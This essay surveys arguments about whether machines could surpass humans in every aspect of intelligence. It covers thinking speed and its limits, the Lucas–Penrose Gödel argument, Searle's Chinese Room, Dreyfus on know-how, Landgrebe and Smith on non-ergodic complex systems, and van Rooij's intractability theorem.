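- **Thinking speed.** More computing power lets a machine go through its steps faster or follow more lines of thought in parallel.
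- **Memory.** Working memory can be far larger than a person's, and current systems have already memorised large parts of the internet.
- **Changing hardware.** An AI system can move to a faster or more efficient computer, possibly while it is running.
- **Exact copying.** People can copy both the program and everything it has learned, and they can back it up, pause it and restart it.
- **Shared learning.** One copy can pass on what it has learned to all the others directly, without having to put it into words.

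Suppose a machine is exactly as good at physics as a particular physicist but thinks 100 times faster. A problem that would occupy the physicist for a forty-year career would take the machine just under five months.

A hundred copies running at the physicist's own speed would also do a century of thinking in a year, and they could try a hundred approaches at once. The single fast mind could build each year of work on all the years before it, while the copies could do so only to the extent that they shared results along the way.

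A human-like mind might not be able to tolerate this. Vinge thought that the prisoner in his example, who thinks a million times faster than people outside, would probably "burn out" within a few weeks of outside time, or tens of thousands of years for the prisoner. Copying offers a way around the problem, since people could restart a tired mind from an earlier backup and give it the notes it had made.

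The greater difficulty is that nothing else speeds up. Say that a project takes the physicist ten years, nine of them spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments. The fast machine gets through the thinking in about a month but still waits a year, so it finishes roughly 9 times sooner, not 100 times. If half of the ten years were waiting, it would finish only about twice as soon. In general, when a fraction $w$ of the work is waiting and the machine thinks $s$ times faster than a person, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

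$$\frac{1}{w + (1-w)/s}$$

However large $s$ becomes, this never exceeds $1/w$. Genewein and colleagues list such delays among the limits on a superintelligence. Living organisms, economies and the weather are too complex to simulate precisely enough, so finding out how they will respond requires experiments, and building things also takes time. A better thinker might reduce $w$ by choosing its experiments more cleverly and so needing fewer of them, but that gain would come from intelligence, not speed.

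### What speed cannot supply

Speeding up a mind lets it do more thinking, but Vinge's example of the dog suggests that speed alone does not enable new kinds of thinking. Vinge added that the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind before speeding it up, but then the difference would come mostly from the rewiring.

It is less clear whether people are in the dog's position for some harder kind of thinking. Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, a post to an online discussion, asked whether a human or canine brain would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough. He observed that anyone of normal intelligence can act as a universal Turing machine, given enough scrap paper. In principle, then, an ordinary person with unlimited time could carry out any computation, including that of a superintelligent program. The programmer Hal Finney (1997), in *Re: Genius dogs*,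 replied that an average person would never arrive at general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long they thought. He suggested testing this by giving an average person unlimited time to solve the hardest problems from Mensa, the high-IQ society.

Both could be right. The person with the scrap paper could work through a genius's program line by line without understanding it, but somebody would first have to find the program, and that takes intelligence. So an average person running 100 times faster might surpass everyone at tasks that mostly take patience but still fail at those that take a genius.

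In 2010 Chalmers did not count extra speed as extra intelligence, but two years later he accepted that the line between them was hard to draw. He imagined a being that achieves in one second as much as the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. That is about 158 million times faster. He thought such a being would be at least as far above people as people are above dogs. But his example starts with hundreds of geniuses, so it shows how much speed and numbers can add to great ability, but not how much they would add to very little ability.

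### Whether the advantages reach every aspect

More computing power helps with some abilities far more than others. Genewein and colleagues note that brute-force search fails even in chess, and that the breakthroughs there came from searching more cleverly. Computing power helps most where a machine can generate many attempts and check them itself, as with games, mathematical proofs and software. It helps less with a task like calming a frightened child, where there may be only one attempt and the result depends on how the child reacts.

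Most of the limits that slow a machine down also slow people down. If a drug trial takes two years, the machine has to wait as long as the doctor for the result. So if computing power does not improve an ability, a machine that had already reached human level in it might stay level with people instead of falling behind.

Whether a machine would match people in every ability before exceeding them depends on how people build it. A successful emulation of a person's brain would have all of that person's abilities, including the ones nobody thought to test. Emulations of the best person in each field would match the best human performance in every field and run faster, but they would be no better at tasks where speed doesn't help. A machine that learns can go beyond people, as AlphaZero did, but nothing guarantees that it will reach human level in every ability on the way. Surpassing humans in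 every aspect of intelligence requires exceeding them in every ability, and neither approach assures that.

Chalmers stated what is missing by replacing intelligence with two quantities. $G$ is an ability that can be used to increase itself, such as skill at designing machines, and $H$ is some other ability that people care about, such as skill at science. He said that $G$ *loosely tracks* $H$ if, for any level of $H$, there is some level of $G$ beyond which every system has at least that much $H$. Even a small gain in $H$ may then require an enormous gain in $G$.

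This reasoning can extend to "every aspect" of intelligence. Suppose that design skill loosely tracks each of 500 human abilities. Each ability then has a level of design skill above which any machine beats the best human. A machine above the highest of those levels would beat the best human at all 500 abilities. However, that level might be out of reach, and a single ability that design skill does not track would break the argument.

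Chalmers did not claim that all abilities would keep up. He thought it more plausible that this would happen for science than for happiness, and he suspected that intelligence might correlate well with calculation and less well with wisdom, depending on how intelligence is measured. He called the general question substantive and open. However, the connection only has to hold for some type of machine that people can build, not for every possible machine.

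He also offered a weaker condition. A good designer need not have an ability itself if it can design something else that has it, just as a coach can train runners who are faster than the coach ever was. This makes it easier for machines to surpass people in each ability separately, but the abilities may end up in different machines, and a collection of specialists may not count as one machine. Even the collection would fall short if some ability, perhaps wisdom, could not be built into anything, however skilled the designer.

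## Objections from logic and from meaning

The emulation argument assumes that a computer could reproduce whatever a brain does. In 1993 Vinge named two "widely respected" arguments against thinking machines, one by Penrose and one by Searle, and accepted that the Singularity might never happen if either was valid. Penrose argued from mathematical logic that people can do something no computer can do. Searle argued that a computer could behave exactly like a person and still understand nothing.

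### Gödel's theorem and the human mathematician

Penrose built on an argument that the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas published in 1961. It starts from the logician Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, a 1931 result about formal systems. A formal system is a set of starting assumptions, or axioms, with rules for deriving further statements, all precise enough for a machine to check every step. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel proved that every consistent formal system that can handle the addition and multiplication of whole numbers leaves some true statement of arithmetic unprovable.

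Gödel showed how to construct such a statement, the system's *Gödel sentence*. It is a formula about numbers, but Gödel used numbers to encode formulas and proofs, so it amounts to "this formula has no proof in the system". If the system proved the formula, it could also verify that proof, and so prove that the formula has a proof. It would then have proved both the formula and its denial, which is a contradiction. A consistent system therefore has no proof of the formula, and since that is what the formula means, the formula is true.

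In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) used this result to argue that no machine can do everything a mind can do:

1. Take any machine that produces truths of arithmetic. It has finitely many parts, so it starts from a limited stock of assumptions and performs a limited number of kinds of operation. Someone could write these down as axioms and rules, and the statements the machine can produce would be the theorems of that formal system.
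2. Construct the system's Gödel sentence.
3. If the machine is consistent, it can never produce that sentence as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
5. The person can do something the machine cannot, so the person is not that machine.
6. The same steps work against any other machine.

Lucas argued that adding the Gödel sentence to the machine's axioms doesn't answer his objection, because it produces a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Even a machine with a built-in routine for adding Gödel sentences forever would have one that the routine never reaches, just as there is no largest whole number.

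The trouble is in the fourth step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) pointed out that a machine could prove this conditional statement as well. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the machine cannot prove that it is consistent, so the person gets further only by knowing that it is. A mathematician might be confident of that for a textbook system with a handful of axioms, but she would have no way of telling whether a program as complicated as a brain contained a contradiction. If it did, the machine could prove its Gödel sentence after all, because in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction.

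Paul Benacerraf doubted that people could even construct the Gödel sentence of such a complex system, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help. Their help might produce the sentence, but it would not show whether the sentence was true.

Lucas was aware of the problem of consistency. He argued that anyone who claims a machine is a complete model of Lucas must accept that the machine is consistent if Lucas is, so he only had to vouch for his own consistency. When the philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines, Lucas answered that people's contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. He added that people have to assume they are consistent to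 think at all.

People may have to assume that their own reasoning is consistent, but the assumption could still be false. A contradiction can also go unnoticed for a long time, so nobody would use it to prove absurdities. Lucas himself mentioned early, informal set theory, which seemed like common sense but turned out to be inconsistent.

### Penrose's later version

In *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), Penrose defended an argument much like Lucas's, and in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) he defended a more careful one. He first argued that mathematicians cannot be following a procedure they could know to be *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements. Chalmers agreed but saw no threat to AI, since people might be following a sound procedure without being able to know that it is sound.

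Penrose thought this position untenable, arguing that mathematicians could break the procedure down into axioms and simple rules and check each one. Chalmers replied that a simulation of a whole brain would not break down so neatly. Logicians can always find an equivalent set of axioms and rules, but those rules might be as hard to check as the brain itself.

Penrose's second argument, near the end of the third chapter of the 1994 book, does not require anyone to inspect the system. In simplified form it goes as follows:

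1. Suppose a mathematician knows that a formal system, F, captures all her reasoning.
2. She knows that her reasoning is sound, so she knows that F is sound. If she adds the true statement "I am F" to F, the larger system, F′, is sound too.
3. She therefore knows that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But she is now reasoning with F plus the knowledge that she is F, which makes her equivalent to F′. She both can and cannot establish the sentence.
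6. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture her reasoning, and neither does any other formal system.

Chalmers noted that the argument shows only that she cannot *know* that she is F. That would still be striking, because it would mean scientists could never discover which program a person's reasoning follows. He thought this version avoided the obvious flaws in the others and that most commentators had overlooked it.

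His own reply was that the contradiction comes from her certainty that she is sound, and has nothing to do with machines. Let $B(A)$ mean that a reasoner believes the statement $A$ with complete certainty. Gödel's technique makes it possible to construct a sentence $G$ for which

$$G \leftrightarrow \neg B(G)$$

$G$ is true exactly when the reasoner does not believe it. Suppose the reasoner is certain that it never believes a contradiction, knows some arithmetic, and can notice its own beliefs and draw conclusions from them. If it believed $G$, it would know that it believed $G$ but also conclude from $G$ that it did not, so it would believe a contradiction. The reasoner can work this out and, being certain that it never believes a contradiction, concludes that it does not believe $G$. That conclusion is equivalent to $G$, so the reasoner now believes $G$ and has contradicted itself.

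This reasoning does not depend on the reasoner being a computer. A human mathematician who was certain of her own soundness would run into the same difficulty, so the assumption to give up seems to be her certainty. She may well be sound, but she cannot be completely sure of it.

The history of mathematics also gives reasons for doubt. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. The theorem is true, but nobody showed that his proof was invalid until 1890. Drew McDermott used this case against Penrose. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Penrose answered that mathematicians' mistakes are correctable, and that only the truths they regard as "unassailable" need to come from a sound system. McDermott found this too vague. Presumably many mathematicians would have called Kempe's theorem unassailable during those eleven years.

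*Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) separates two parts of mathematicians' work, choosing the assumptions for a problem and deriving results from them. Gödel's theorem limits the derivations. Choosing assumptions is fallible, and nobody has reduced it to exact rules. According to the paper, there is no apparent reason why a machine could not do it too. Lucas had considered a machine that adopts unproved assumptions provisionally and drops them if they lead to contradictions. He thought it would still need rules for choosing them, and that those rules would give it a Gödel sentence. He may be right, but it is even harder to be sure that a machine is consistent if it guesses.

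Most philosophers and logicians find the arguments of Lucas and Penrose not fully convincing, according to *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), though they disagree about what is wrong with them. In a 1951 lecture, Gödel drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, or there are mathematical problems of a certain kind that are absolutely unsolvable. Someone who believes that minds are machines can accept the second option, which would limit people and machines alike and so give people no advantage.

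### What would follow if Lucas were right

Lucas himself expected people to build machines that outdo human minds, perhaps "in nearly all respects", and he called the question each machine would fail to answer "rather niggling, even trivial". Alan Turing had already remarked that finding a question one machine cannot answer is only a petty triumph, because other machines could answer it. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are superior.

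If Lucas were right, every machine would be worse than some person at one task, recognising the truth of its own Gödel sentence. The claim that machines can be "better than the best person at each task" would then be false if taken literally. His argument would not rule out machines that are "better on average", or better at "virtually all tasks", as DeepMind puts it. A machine could still design computer chips, treat patients and prove every theorem that mathematicians care about.

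Even the single exception is doubtful, because people have the same kind of limitation. C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, but anyone else, including a suitable machine, can assert it without contradiction. If such a failure shows that a machine does not surpass Lucas, it also shows that Lucas does not surpass the machine.

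Lucas's answer to the consistency problem also depends on the claim that the machine is a model of his mind. If someone claims only that a machine is better at mathematics than Lucas, he could not infer the machine's consistency from his own. Without knowing that the machine is consistent, he could not conclude that its Gödel sentence is true.

Penrose went much further, holding that consciousness must arise from quantum processes that no computer can reproduce. He looked for them in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. Critics such as Stanley Klein doubted that quantum effects could influence the firing of neurons at the brain's temperature. If Penrose were right, the brain might use such processes for many things besides Gödel sentences, and ordinary computers might fall short in those as well. But the logical argument gives no evidence of that. Chalmers added in 2012 that an ordinary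 AI system able to manipulate physical objects might build a device that uses the same processes.

Lucas similarly conceded that, above some level of complexity, an artefact that people built might become unpredictable even in principle, answer Gödel's question correctly and have "a mind of its own". He would then have said it was no longer a machine. That is a dispute over a word, because people would still have built, out of electronic parts, something that could think as well as they can or better.

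### The Chinese Room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, John Searle (1980) argued against what he called "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. He did not object to "weak AI", the use of computers as tools for studying the mind.

His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger in a restaurant, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. When people are asked whether the man ate the hamburger, they say no, although the story never mentions it. Schank's program could give such answers too, because it contained general information about restaurants.

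Searle imagined doing a computer program's work by hand. He is locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing, though he knows no Chinese. People outside pass in a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and then a third, with rules for passing certain symbols back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes, and does not know that the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and the symbols he returns answers. In time the rules become so good, and he follows them so well, that nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he still understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, and so does not understand Chinese either.

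The systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the store of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

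This answer depends on the principle that if a person does not understand something, no system inside the person does. That principle is not obvious. A laptop's operating system cannot run an old console's games, but a simulated console running on the laptop can. Searle did consider the suggestion that he would contain two systems, one for English and one for Chinese. He objected that the English system knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese system knows only which squiggle follows which. But whether the Chinese system knows more than that is the point in dispute. The laptop example shows that the principle can fail, but it does not show that the Chinese system understands anything.

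The robot reply, from Yale, is that a computer would understand if it controlled a body with a camera for eyes and working arms and legs. Searle noted that this concedes that handling symbols is not enough. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he sends out move the limbs, but he doesn't know this and is still just matching shapes.

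Searle gave the same kind of answer to the proposal that a program could understand Chinese by simulating every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man who follows instructions for opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse. The system produces the right answers, but neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. On this view, a brain emulation would copy the pattern of the brain's activity without its power to produce understanding. Chalmers disagrees, and holds that a system that duplicates the brain's internal computational structure would also have the important features of a mind.

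Searle's argument is compatible with machines performing as well as people, or better. In his example, the room's answers are already indistinguishable from a native speaker's. His reasoning would work just as well if the rule book produced better answers than any Chinese speaker could give, because the man inside still would not understand them. The claim that a lack of understanding would eventually lead to poor answers is a different objection, which tests could settle.

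The Chinese Room is an objection to the claim that machines can surpass humans in every aspect of intelligence only if understanding counts as an aspect of intelligence in its own right, apart from what a system can do with it. Chalmers sets the objection aside by measuring intelligence wholly by behaviour, and argues that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

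Even if surpassing humans in intelligence requires understanding, Searle's argument rules out only some machines. He denied that anything understands *solely* because it runs the right program. But asked whether a machine could think, he answered "obviously, yes", because people are such machines. He thought an artificial nervous system sufficiently like the human one could think, and perhaps a device with quite different chemistry could too.

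Vinge seems to have given Searle's argument too much weight. He predicted that if Penrose or Searle was right, hardware would stop improving because nobody could automate the complex work of designing it. That might follow from a version of Penrose's argument in which computers lack some ability that designers need, but it does not follow from Searle's. If people outside Searle's room passed in questions about chip design, the right rule book would produce usable designs whether or not anyone understood them. Searle's argument supports only the other half of Vinge's prediction, that no program would ever "wake up".

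### Know-how and the body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus raised a different objection in 1972, when much AI research consisted of writing rules for computers to follow. He argued that human skill depends on having a body and on know-how that nobody can write down as rules. A cyclist stays upright without being able to explain how, and a beginner who memorised a page of instructions would still fall off. If much of intelligence is like this, programmers cannot give it to a machine by writing out what people know.

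Unlike Searle, Dreyfus was making a claim about performance. A machine without know-how would do worse than people, and anyone could see it.

The part about rules largely does not apply to learning systems. Engineers make a program that recognises faces by giving it many examples and a procedure for adjusting its internal numbers whenever it gets one wrong, rather than by describing what a face looks like. AlphaZero started with the rules of chess but no rules for playing it well. Such systems still run on exact instructions for multiplying and adding numbers, but Dreyfus had a different kind of rule in mind. According to Chalmers, he denied that the brain works by following rules for handling symbols but allowed that it might be a mechanical system of another kind, such as a network of simple connected units. Modern learning systems are networks of roughly that kind.

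Neural networks do not escape Searle's objection in the same way. A clerk could do all of a network's multiplications on paper, and so recognise faces or answer questions in Chinese, without knowing what any of the numbers meant.

The part about the body is harder to dismiss for a system that learns only from text, because know-how that people cannot put into words is mostly missing from what they write. A program might infer some of it. From many accounts of accidents, for example, it might learn that a cyclist should steer towards the side on which the bicycle is falling, but it would still be far from able to ride. A nurse who finds a vein by touch relies on sensations that hardly anyone has described in detail.

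Recordings of skilled movements could fill part of this gap, and robots could learn the rest by practising. Some critics stress the importance of the body and culture, but Chalmers replied that engineers can simply give an AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems. His reply is optimistic about the engineering, but it does counter the claim that machines could never have such skills. Practice would still take more time and human help for robots than for AlphaZero, which could play game after game against itself inside a computer. A robot learning to carry hot soup has to wait for each attempt to finish, and someone has to clean up any spills.

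## The objection that human intelligence cannot be modelled or learned

Two groups have recently argued against the second premise of the possibility claim, that people can discover how to build a machine that surpasses them. Both accept that the brain is a physical system and that thinking needs nothing beyond it. The AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that nobody can obtain a good enough mathematical model of human intelligence. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues argue that no machine could learn human-like behaviour from examples in a realistic amount of time.

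### The argument from complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that for mathematical reasons no machine can equal human intelligence, let alone exceed it. Their reasoning, which they restate in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, a paper of October 2026, has five steps:

1. Human intelligence is the product of a complex system, the human organism living in a natural and social environment.
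2. Complex systems are *non-ergodic*: what one of them does over time can differ permanently from the average over many possible cases.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of such a system. People can make only partial models, for limited purposes.
4. Computers can only run mathematical models.
5. So no computer can reproduce the behaviour that comes from human intelligence, and a faster computer would not help.

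"Complex" has a technical meaning here. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that depend on context, energy keeps flowing in and out, and the range of possible states changes over time. A mechanical watch is complicated, but a few equations describe what it does, so Landgrebe and Smith would call it a "logic system" instead.

Reviewers took the book seriously. Saba (2022), in a review also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, called it "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI". An Astral Codex Ten reader chose it for *Your Book Review* after looking for the best technical case against an imminent AI doomsday. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, found the main argument original and identified its third step, the claim that AI systems cannot adequately model complex systems, as crucial.

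Landgrebe and Smith (2019) made an earlier version of the argument in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*. They reasoned that there can be no mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue, so no program can implement one, and a machine that cannot emulate human dialogue does not have general intelligence. Language models have made this hard to defend as it stands, because they converse at length even though nobody has written down equations for conversation. Either a trained network counts as a mathematical model of a good deal of dialogue, or programs can converse without such a model.

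In 2026 Landgrebe and Smith described language models as "huge implicit" models, but only partial ones. This leaves open how good a partial model can become.

### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories. For some changing quantity $X(t)$, this means

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

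The left side is the average of $X$ along a single history as the time $T$ grows without limit. The right side, $E[X]$, is the expected value across all possible histories. Rolling dice is ergodic because one die rolled a million times has about the same average, 3.5, as a million dice rolled once each. An ergodic system cannot get trapped in one region of its possible states, so watching it for long enough reveals everything it tends to do.

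Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's whole wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal chances. The expected factor is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.6) = 1.05$$

which suggests growth of 5 per cent per round. But a player who plays for a long time wins about half the rounds and loses about half, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$. The typical factor per round is therefore $\sqrt{0.9}$, or about 0.949, a loss of about 5 per cent.

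Suppose every player starts with $100. After two rounds the four equally likely results are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, although three of the four results are losses. After 100 rounds the expected wealth is about $13,150, but a player who has won exactly half the rounds has 52 cents. A few enormous winners account for the high average. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) explains that an expected value of this kind corresponds to what people would get by pooling and sharing. If thousands of players pooled their money and divided it equally after every round, each player's wealth would grow by nearly 5 per cent a round.

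The example shows that an average can badly mislead an individual, but it gives no reason to think that non-ergodic processes are hard to model. A few lines of code can simulate this gamble perfectly. A program given data from a thousand rounds could estimate the two factors, show that players should not stake everything, and find a smaller stake that is typically profitable. Someone who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round multiplies it by 1.125 after a win and by 0.9 after a loss, so it typically grows by about 0.6 per cent per round.

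A simpler example also shows that a non-ergodic process can be predictable. A bag holds one coin with two heads and one with two tails, and someone draws a coin at random and tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic because any one history is all heads or all tails, while the average across histories is half heads. After the first toss, anyone can predict all the rest.

Landgrebe and Smith themselves warn that the gamble does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. So whatever makes a system impossible to model would have to be something other than non-ergodicity, such as rules that keep changing.

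### Learning from the past in a changing world

Their case against machine learning is about change of this kind. In supervised learning, a program $f$ gives an answer $f(x_i)$ to each of $n$ training examples, and the training procedure adjusts the program to reduce its average error:

$$\hat{R}_n(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct answer and $\ell$ is a penalty for missing it. A low average error in training is evidence that the error will be low on later cases if those cases come from the same fixed distribution, meaning that the same sorts of cases turn up as often as before and have the same answers. A program that learned to forecast a shop's sales when the shop had no competitors might be badly wrong in the month a competitor opens next door.

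Landgrebe and Smith hold that people always live in such conditions. They argue that the data a machine receives in use will never match its training data, so excellent results in training and testing don't guarantee that it will perform well afterward.

This supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. Without a guarantee, the machine may fail, but it may also succeed, because some things usually stay the same when others change. For example, the shop's customers will still buy more umbrellas when it rains. How much a change matters depends on the program and the change, so no general theorem about guarantees can settle it.

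The argument also concerns a program that stops learning before anyone uses it. But developers can retrain a program on new data, and a program that learns by trial and error, as AlphaZero did, produces its own examples. A machine that kept learning would still sometimes be out of date, as people are.

People also have to learn from a limited past. *Why machines will still not rule the world* grants that the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and defines intelligence as this ability. "Without any preparation" is an exaggeration, since an adult has learned throughout childhood and inherited the results of a very long evolution. More importantly, Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists. If they are right that the brain is a material system and copes with a changing world, at least one material system can do so.

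They would answer that a computer, unlike a brain, can only run models. That may be so, but their argument then depends on this difference. The changing world doesn't support their argument, because it causes the same trouble for brains as for computers.

Landgrebe and Smith also make a testable prediction. They expect machines to fail on sequences absent from their training data, where a sequence is made of tokens, the pieces of text that language models process. Taken literally, this is already false. Ten plausible words for each of thirty positions give $10^{30}$ possible sentences, far more than any training set could contain, so much of what people type into a language model is new to it. A more charitable reading is that machines will fail on new kinds of problem.

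### Whether a machine has to model the brain

The five steps are about reproducing human behaviour, but a machine could surpass people without reproducing it. Aircraft fly faster and carry more than any bird, and their designers did not need to model one. Landgrebe and Smith count all of inanimate nature as complex, so by their standard nobody can fully model the air around a wing, but partial models were good enough to design aircraft.

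In *Why machines do not understand*, Landgrebe and Smith (2023) replied to one critic, Anders Søgaard, who thought that machines could come to understand language. They argued that machines can at best partially emulate the human mind and body, as a forecast partially emulates the weather. This comparison supports the other side, because a computer's weather forecast, though incomplete, is much better than what anyone could predict by looking at the sky. To surpass people, a machine needs better partial models than people have, not complete ones, which people also lack.

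Aircraft are an imperfect comparison because carrying passengers quickly is a definite task that engineers could measure and work towards, and airliners still cannot do everything birds can, such as landing on a twig or feeding themselves. Landgrebe and Smith think that intelligence consists in handling situations that nobody specified in advance. A machine might therefore beat people at every task anyone had thought to set and still do worse when something unforeseen happened. Machines would then surpass humans in most paid work, but not in *every* aspect of intelligence. But the prediction that machines would do worse in unforeseen situations is about performance, and the mathematics of ergodicity does not establish it.

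*Why machines will still not rule the world* adds that much of human intelligence is practical and unconscious, and that nobody could ever supply training data for it. This argument resembles Dreyfus's point about know-how and has the same weakness, since a robot can generate data by practising.

### Their answers to the emulation argument

If people could copy a brain, they would not need a theory of intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith argue that no one can supply the equations and starting state a computer would need to simulate a brain, though they do not deny that a computer could run the simulation if it had them. A full physical simulation would require the quantum state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles and would have to include the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information.

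Nobody is likely to measure all that, but Chalmers's version of the argument requires only that the emulation behave approximately as the brain does. The particles in a person's brain are never in exactly the same state twice, yet the person stays about as intelligent from one minute to the next, so most of this detail cannot matter. Landgrebe and Smith object that intelligence requires the whole system to work, and point out that drugs and illnesses that disturb part of it impair thinking. This is good evidence that some details matter, but it does not show that people could never find out which ones.

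They also argue that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system, and would not predict what its environment will do. The same limits apply to the person whose brain is simulated. An exact simulation of a physicist would do physics as well as the physicist does, even though it would be no better at predicting next year's news.

Defenders of neural networks have another theoretical argument, the universal approximation theorem. George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved that a network with a single layer of units between input and output can match any continuous function as closely as anyone likes, as long as the inputs stay within a bounded range. Landgrebe and Smith reply, correctly, that the theorem does not show that training will find the right network, and that it assumes a fixed function for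 the network to match. The theorem counters the claim that neural networks are too simple to represent intelligent behaviour, but it leaves open whether they can learn it.

Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no machine will ever have general intelligence, and they call this conclusion "modal and universal". Yet they accept that simulation may be possible in principle, and say that the relevant models are unobtainable in practice. Whether people can obtain such models in practice depends on their instruments and methods, which improve. They may be right that no improvement will ever be enough, but they have not given an argument for this.

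### Van Rooij's theorem

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) assumes the opposite, that human thinking is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person exists in principle. The paper claims to prove that finding such a program by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the work required grows far faster than the complexity of the situations.

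They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like machine under ideal conditions. She has perfect data on what people do in different situations, as much of it as she has time to collect, and may use any method of machine learning, including those nobody has invented yet. The formal version of her task has these parts:

- A situation $s$ is a string of $n$ zeros and ones, so $n$ measures how complicated situations can be.
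- $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of those that a person might show in situation $s$.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the probability distribution from which she draws examples, each a situation paired with a behaviour.
- $K$ is the greatest length of program that she can store.

She has to find a program $A$, no longer than $K$, for which

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \varepsilon(n)$$

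The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a random situation. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by chance, and $\varepsilon(n)$ is a small margin. If ten of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like in each situation, chance gives 1 per cent, and the program needs to do only slightly better. Her method doesn't have to work every time, but its probability of success, $\delta(n)$, must not be negligible. Both $\varepsilon(n)$ and $\delta(n)$ may shrink as $n$ grows, but no faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed number $d$.

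A method is tractable if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. For $n = 100$, a method that takes $n^3$ steps takes a million steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in a thousandth of a second. The same computer would need about 40 trillion years to finish a method that takes $2^n$ steps.

The proof uses an artificial puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can draw examples that each consist of a string and a yes-or-no label, and knows that one of two things is true. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to say which. This sounds easy, but it follows from work by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara that the puzzle is intractable. Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

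1. Suppose Dr Ingenia has a tractable method for learning human-like behaviour.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance and give her method the examples, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
3. Test the program that the method produces on fresh examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program does noticeably better than chance, a perfect program exists. If not, it doesn't.
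5. This would be a tractable way to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, which has none. So Dr Ingenia has no such method.

Like most results about hard problems, this one depends on an unproved assumption, that P and NP are different. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly. A finished sudoku grid, for example, is easy to check but seems much harder to find (Quanta Magazine, 2023). Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as everything in NP, but it would be easy if P and NP were the same class. Hardly anyone expects that, and the assumption is reasonable when extended to methods that make random choices.

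Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system people build in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, and that existing systems are "decoys". They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because a quick way to make and assemble the pieces would be a quick way to build the whole, which would contradict the theorem.

### The assumption about the data

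The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts that Perfect-vs-Chance is hard but argues that the error is in the second step of the proof. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on data about human behaviour, but the proof gives it data from an arbitrary source, on which it may well fail. Failing on that data would not show whether she can learn how people behave.

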